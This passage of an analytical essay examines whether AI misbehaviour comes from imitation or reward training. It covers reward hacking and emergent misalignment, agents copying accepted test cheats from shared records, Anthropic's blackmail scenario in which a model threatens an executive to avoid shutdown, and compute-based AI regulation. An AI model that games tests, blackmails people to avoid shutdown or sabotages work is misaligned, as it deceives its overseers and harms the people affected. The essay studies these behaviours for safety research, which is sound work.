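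The other explanation is that training only strengthens a habit of cheating. Whatever in the network produced the cheat becomes stronger, much as Turner describes, and acts again in similar enough situations. This predicts more cheating on other tests, but it doesn't explain why a model would start praising Nazis.

The character explanation accounts better for the fine-tuning results. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with examples that contained no misconduct, only odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so the models could not have learned a habit of cheating from them. The prompt about a malicious assistant still prevented most of the misalignment. Evidence from inside the models also supports this explanation. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on misconduct strengthens internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation.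 Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

The habit explanation fits Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment better. Their models learned a collection of tricks that worked best on software tasks and hardly affected anything else. They also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling a model in the strongest terms that cheating was unsafe and never acceptable while continuing to reward it. If each cheat were evidence of character, cheating despite that order should be strong evidence of bad character. Cheating fell for a while and then recovered, but the model became no more misaligned. It never mentioned the order in its reasoning, so it may have learned to ignore that part of the prompt.

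A finding by Golechha and colleagues might connect the two. With a strong KL penalty, some models reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. These models were less misaligned than ones that reasoned openly about the cheat. Perhaps a memorized cheat remains a habit, whereas cheating after deliberation reflects the model's character. They compared only a few runs, so this is little more than a guess.

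Jose and Stastny's documents are a problem for the simplest version of the character explanation, because a model that regards cheating as respectable shouldn't infer malice from it. One could answer that the model's inferences depend on associations from pretraining and not on the opinion it expresses. But unless those associations can be measured in advance, the explanation can fit any result.

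Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by training a model to cheat while suppressing the features that Vetter and colleagues identified. If the cheating spreads to new tests through habit and the hostility comes from a change in character, the hostility should disappear and the cheating should spread as before. If one change in character produces both, the model should still learn to cheat on the training tasks but cheat less on unfamiliar ones. The answer matters to developers because they can contain a habit by fixing the tests, but a change in character would show up where there are no tests to fix.

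### Cheating without any training

A model can also start cheating without being trained to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, and told them not to work around the tests. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

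Team members worked on the same problem, so some problems may have tempted all of them to cheat. But Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for Luna. Luna's rate started so high because the instructions for teams said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which was enough by itself to make many agents cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

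The record showed agents that cheating had been accepted and how to do it. The acceptance mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed it. But even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

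Agents have also picked up cheating that nobody planted. Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the system that evaluated their work, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions. Some agents held back at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, and others warned about it.

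This is imitation in the everyday sense of doing what others do, which is easily confused with imitation training. In imitation training, a demonstration changes the model's parameters and affects every later conversation, whereas in Vaid's experiments it changes only the text the agent reads. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Copying others also doesn't show that a model is "just an imitator", since Luna is a reasoning model and has had reward training too.

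The two kinds of imitation would combine if developers collected the accepted submissions and fine-tuned the next model on them. A filter that keeps only passing attempts would keep the cheats and discard every honest solution to a problem with a faulty test. Vaid considers it an open question whether this fine-tuning would cause lasting misalignment. The training prompts would be unhelpful at best, because each cheat would be paired with an instruction forbidding it, which is the opposite of inoculation.

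## Where public and policy discussion runs the two together

Public arguments about AI often describe a model by only one of the two kinds of training it has had. Some people call a chatbot an imitator and conclude that it can't want anything. Others call it a reward maximizer and conclude that it will try to take control of its reward. Most of these statements are true of some system, such as a base model or an idealized agent, but become misleading when applied to the products companies sell.

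### "Just a next-word predictor"

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that AIs produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". In a 2026 reply in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper wrote that this describes only the first stage of training. To show what that stage produces, Piper downloaded the base model of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model continued the instruction as more text, producing a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and an unanswered question.

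Harper's description fits a base model much better than ChatGPT or Claude, but Piper's demonstration exaggerates the difference. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, as Piper acknowledges, so it differs from Claude in size as well as training. A large base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt contains some sample conversations. Piper also attributes "almost all of the intelligent behavior" we see to the work done after pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Yue, Chen and colleagues that base models, given enough attempts, solve at least as many maths problems as their reward-trained versions.

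The next stage Piper describes is instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what the prompt asks. Developers can do this with example answers alone, which is still imitation. So a model that follows instructions has had training beyond pretraining, but not necessarily reward training.

Piper also points out that a chatbot can write grammatical but very surprising text on request, and asks how a machine that only produces the most likely next word could produce the least likely. This is a weak argument, because the prediction depends on the request, and a request for surprising text is usually followed by surprising text.

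A commenter on the article argues that Harper was right because all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and almost all the information is in the base model. The commenter is right about the output format and probably about the information. But a prediction is a forecast that can be checked against what happens. If 5% of programmers hardcode the answer to a failing test and a reward-trained model gives hardcoding a probability of 80%, the model is a terrible forecaster of programmers, and its developers have no plans to make it a better one. The trained Claude model that gave "heads" 88% and "tails" 1% would likewise be a poor forecaster of coin flips.

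Piper proposes a more accurate slogan, that these systems interpret text and identify the response that will get "the highest approval from their creators". This replaces a description of imitation training with one of reward training. It fairly describes what RL from human feedback rewards, but a model trained this way may still answer mostly from habits it learned by imitation. It also leaves out RL on checkable tasks, where a hardcoded answer can score well even though the model's creators would disapprove of it.

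Piper's evidence from what models can do is more persuasive. While Piper worked on the article, Claude was modifying a video game. It had added three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, it found the screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. This is good evidence against Harper's claim that language models aren't smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense", whichever kind of training produced the ability.

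In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that commenters who call AI "just a next-token predictor" confuse levels of optimization. Evolution optimized people for survival and reproduction. The genome couldn't hold everything a person needs to know, so people evolved learning algorithms, the most powerful of which may work by predicting the next sensory input. Those algorithms produced a brain that does arithmetic by carrying the one. People doing a sum aren't thinking about reproduction, and they don't feel like they are predicting sense data. In AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of the brain's learning algorithm. The resulting network can also do the sum by something like ordinary arithmetic.

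This reply is stronger than Piper's because it applies even to a base model with no later training, so it still works if the commenter is right that fine-tuning adds little. But it shows only that one can't infer a network's thoughts from the objective that trained it. Showing that those thoughts resemble human ones takes evidence from inside the network.

Alexander's argument against calling a model "just a predictor" also counts against saying, as people on the other side of the debate do, that a model is "just maximizing its reward". If training on prediction doesn't produce a system that thinks about prediction, then training on reward needn't produce one that thinks about reward. Turner uses the same comparison with evolution to make that point.

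### Sutton on goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, objects to language models for a different reason. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that they mimic people instead of figuring out what to do. He considers having goals the essence of intelligence, and says that a system without them is only behaving. When Patel suggests that a language model does have a goal, next-token prediction, Sutton answers that this doesn't count because a model that predicts tokens doesn't affect which tokens arrive.

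This is right as an account of pretraining. The text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change it. Cohen and Hutter give the same reason for not fearing that a predictor will seize computers to improve its accuracy.

Sutton then concludes more broadly that large language models have no goals and therefore no standard of better or worse. Patel objects that a model had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replies that mathematics is different, more like standard planning, and that there models "can have a goal to find the proof". This concession is easy to miss under the conversation's sweeping headline, but it implies that, by Sutton's own standard, whether a language model has a goal depends on how it was trained and on which tasks.

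Sutton distinguishes mathematics from the empirical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. Coding agents fall awkwardly between the two. During RL, a coding agent runs commands on a real computer, sees what happens and gets a score for the result. Sutton says that language models have no ground truth because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. That describes a base model well but not a coding agent trained with RL, because the tests its code must pass do define what is right, though sometimes badly.

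A model with no goal in its training objective can also pick up goals from the people or programs it imitates. Kobayashi and colleagues' network learned only to predict actions, yet it could reach a chosen destination from many starting points. Sutton quotes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The network seems to have that computational part, but it has no lasting preference for one destination over another, and this lack is closer to what Sutton is complaining about.

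Sutton also objects that a deployed model doesn't learn from surprises, because its parameters no longer change. Reward training before release doesn't answer this objection. Patel responds that models do change course within a conversation, as when one writes that its approach to a maths problem was wrong and starts again. Laskin and colleagues' transformer even improved from one attempt to the next with frozen parameters. But such changes last only as long as the record of them stays in the input. Sutton's criticism of how companies build models today is therefore fair, but it has nothing to do with whether those models have goals.

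Patel also makes the opposite mistake, calling next-token training "very short-horizon RL" and saying in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL. The episode is a token long." This leaves out the inverse weighting in Wu and colleagues' translation, without which a model would learn only the programmers' most common action. The next token in the data also comes from the author whatever the model guessed, so the model never experiences the consequences of a choice. Sutton's objection is about those consequences, so calling imitation a form of RL doesn't answer it.

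Patel's account of how the two kinds of training fit together is more convincing than Sutton's. Patel describes imitation as supplying a prior, a set of reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that the model gets some answers right and experience can then build on them. This prior only needs to be a distribution over attempts that gives a checker some successes to reinforce. Sutton objects that a prior must be a belief about some truth and that imitation has no truth to be about, but the prior doesn't need to be such a belief to serve this purpose.

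Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is a more favorable view than the "dead end" in the title of Patel's interview.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in fictional scenarios. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some coverage treated the resulting threats as a machine fighting for its life.

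Benj Edwards gave the opposite account in Ars Technica that August, in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* He points out that models have learned from decades of science fiction about rebellious AIs, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, so a researcher who sets up a similar scene is asking the model "to complete a familiar story pattern". On this account, a threat to Kyle is no more surprising than a murder mystery from a model trained on many detective novels, and the model has no desire to be like the AIs it imitates.

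Edwards explains the behaviour entirely by imitation, though the models in the study had all had reward training as well. The explanation could easily have been wrong. RL might have taught the models to remove whatever stood between them and a finished task, including Kyle. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where the behaviour came from in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They considered three possibilities:

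- The training meant to make Claude well behaved had accidentally encouraged the blackmail.
- Some other part of post-training, such as the training for ability, had generalized badly.
- The safety training didn't cover situations of this kind, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the third was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, without tool use, whereas the model in the blackmail scenario works as an agent. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often when it was. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a story about an AI and had partly stopped playing the character that safety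 training had shaped.

They also tried changing how the model predicts AIs will behave, by training a base model on invented stories, unrelated to blackmail, in which an AI behaves admirably. After ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model given the same chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they trained on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

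This shows that the expectations a model learns from text affect the blackmail. It doesn't prove that they caused it, since a remedy can work without correcting the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. The better evidence against the two reward-based explanations is that misalignment fell during RL, even in the comparison run without the new documents. If rewards had been teaching the model to blackmail people, misalignment should have risen. This result covers only the RL that Anthropic used in these experiments. The o3 versions that increasingly sided with their grader were trained with a different kind of RL and studied for a different tendency.

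So Edwards was largely right about where the behaviour came from, at least in Claude, but that origin doesn't make the behaviour any safer. As The Next Web (2026) remarks, it makes no difference to Kyle whether the message in his inbox came from genuine self-preservation or from a statistical pattern that mimics it. The same is true for any agent that can actually send email. A model that behaves badly whenever its situation resembles a film plot is unsafe, because real situations sometimes resemble one and people can construct such situations on purpose.

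The cause does matter to the developers who have to fix the problem. If a reward had been responsible, they would have had to find and change it. Because the problem came from a gap in the safety training, they had to decide what to fill the gap with. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious choice, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The average rate of misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant's actions were the same in both sets of examples, so the model was evidently learning from the explanations too.

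Training on examples in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice produced a similar improvement. It took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the best version of the scenarios resembling the test. Almost all the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Reward training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took existing RL exercises in refusing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools that the model could use. The requests were unchanged and the tools were no use for them, but after this training the model behaved better as an agent. The bad conduct had come mostly from human writing, and RL helped correct it. This is nearly the reverse of what people would predict if they associate imitation with human decency and reward with ruthlessness.

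The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. That figure needs some care because Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures, in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted with fraud while working as agents.

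The original study was partly aimed at politicians. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic did say in its report that the exact scenarios were unlikely in the real world. But a story about an AI that blackmails an executive to avoid being shut down suggests a motive that the study hadn't established. A policymaker who heard the story in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that models were acquiring a will to survive. The later work supports the less dramatic conclusion that safety training in one kind of situation doesn't reliably carry over to another.

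### Bengio on reward maximizers

Yoshua Bengio, whose workshop slide Turner challenged, has described language models differently over time. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), he wrote that current language models had "little or no agency" but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop to carry out a task. He named reinforcement learning as the known way to train goal-directed systems. This distinction between language models and goal-directed systems was about right in 2023, but it would be badly out of date as a description of today's coding agents.

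A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio dismissed the claim that AIs "just predict the next word", arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what a system can do and what it intends. Bengio also warned people who expect advanced AI to be kind not to assume that it will share human instincts, since "the way we currently design them (as reward maximizers for example)" points in a very different direction.

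That phrase is true of the training algorithm but not necessarily of the policy it produces. Bengio corrects it a little later in the same essay, observing that engineers "do not directly design the AI's behavior, only how it learns". If so, they have designed a process that favours high reward and must still find out whether it produces a reward maximizer.

The strongest version appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio wrote with Cohen and others in 2025. They state that a trained RL agent "continues trying to act so as to maximize the rewards it anticipates", even if it receives no rewards after deployment. They compare such an agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. The grown bear realizes it can take the fish, and then has no reason to care what the trainer wants.

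The analogy assumes that the network wants reward, which is what it is supposed to show. A bear evolved to want fish, so its trainer can use a desire that already exists. A network has no desire for reward when training starts. For the analogy to hold, one would have to show that the network came to want reward during training. The experiments on o3 give some reason to take that possibility seriously.

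The paper also includes a counterexample to its general statement, the CoinRun agent, which didn't keep trying to maximize the reward it was trained with. The wording is more careful elsewhere. For example, the argument about tampering is limited to "a smart reward-motivated agent". With that condition, the argument is much the same as the one Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made in 2022 and may well be sound, but readers go wrong when they drop the condition.

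Much of Bengio's case for caution still holds after the correction. The paper argues that nearly any goal can lead a capable agent to seek power and protect itself, because both help it achieve that goal. Even an agent that only wanted its tests to pass could be dangerous for this reason. The correction changes where to look for trouble. Somebody who expects a mixture of proxies and imitated characters, rather than reward maximizers, will test how models behave in unfamiliar situations instead of guarding the memory location that holds the score.

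Turner worries about how such claims affect policy. In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner complains that lobbyists, activists and researchers were in Washington asking for policies, some of which seemed to rest on "erroneous or unsound arguments". A policy can be sensible even if one argument for it fails, so each proposal needs to be assessed separately.

### Barring long-term planners

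Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues made one such proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They define a long-term planning agent as, roughly, an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They argue that testing the agents first wouldn't be enough, because a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

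The definition clearly covers an RL agent that learned everything from a reward spread over years, and clearly excludes a base model. The models that companies sell are harder to classify. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text and then rewards it for finishing software projects that take several days. The training algorithm favours whatever leads to a finished project, which looks like a preference for some plans over others. But nobody designed the network to compare plans, and it may be following habits it picked up from programmers. Whether the definition covers this model depends largely on whether "designed to" refers to what the developers were trying to get or to what the network ended up doing, and on whether several days counts as a long time.

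Suppose another company trains a model only to imitate that one. The student has never received a reward, so a rule about training methods would not cover it. If it copies its teacher well, it will plan as far ahead as its teacher does and may take on some of its teacher's dispositions. Such a rule could also miss a company that used repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning.

A regulator could try to close this gap by extending the rule to any model that had learned from a long-term planner's output, but the rule would soon cover nearly every model. Such output is now widespread, because developers include synthetic text in pretraining and the internet contains a great deal of writing by reward-trained models.

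A regulator could instead classify models by what they do. That would cover the student as well as the teacher, but it relies on behavioural tests, and the reason for the ban was that such tests can't be trusted with very capable agents. Training records are easier to verify but also easier to get around. A regulator would probably need both tests and records, using the records to decide which models deserve the most suspicion.

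Bengio's own research programme avoids part of this problem by proposing a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting to imitate or please anybody. A base model is also a predictor, but it estimates what somebody would write next. If most people who write about a subject are wrong, it will predict well by repeating their errors. The Scientist AI is supposed to estimate whether a statement is true, given theories that explain why people wrote what they did.

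The paper proposes to keep such a system from becoming an agent by fixing its training objective independently of anything it does in the world. The system could also answer as if it didn't exist, so that it couldn't gain by making a prediction that brings itself about, such as an election forecast that sways voters. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting from acting more carefully than most of the public debate does.

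### What a compute total leaves out

Laws already in force don't address planning and mostly rely on the amount of computation that went into a model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, counting pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

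Adding everything together is sensible if the aim is to find the most capable models, since developers can buy ability at any stage. A law that counted only pretraining would have missed much of the computation behind a model like Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more than its pretraining did. But the total gives no information about the mixture. Here are three imaginary models, with computation in units of $10^{26}$ operations:

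| | Pretraining | RL | Imitating a teacher | Total | Above SB 53's threshold | Hardcodes a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light RL | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | Yes | 12.5% |
| Heavy RL | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | Yes | 80% |
| Student of the heavy-RL model | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | No | 80% |

The first two models have the same total computation, so the law treats them alike, though one hardcodes more than six times as often as the other. The third used a sixtieth of the computation and falls below the threshold, yet it behaves like its teacher on this task. The hardcoding rates are illustrative, and more RL does not necessarily lead to more hardcoding. A developer with good tests could use seven times as much computation for RL and get a more honest model.

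A student of this kind would also fall below the European threshold. The threshold counts the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, but generating text takes far less computation than training the model that writes it. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a clause allows for the fact that a small model can get its abilities from a large one. But it still sorts models by cost, and a student that falls below the $5 million threshold can inherit a bad habit as easily as one above it.

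Legislators chose these thresholds as rough measures of ability. The thresholds work tolerably well for that purpose, but they were not meant to measure what a model will pursue. A regulator who wanted to know about that would have to ask developers how much computation each training stage used, what they rewarded and how they checked it, and which other models' outputs went into the training data. The last question matters most for small models, which now fall outside the rules because they were cheap to train.
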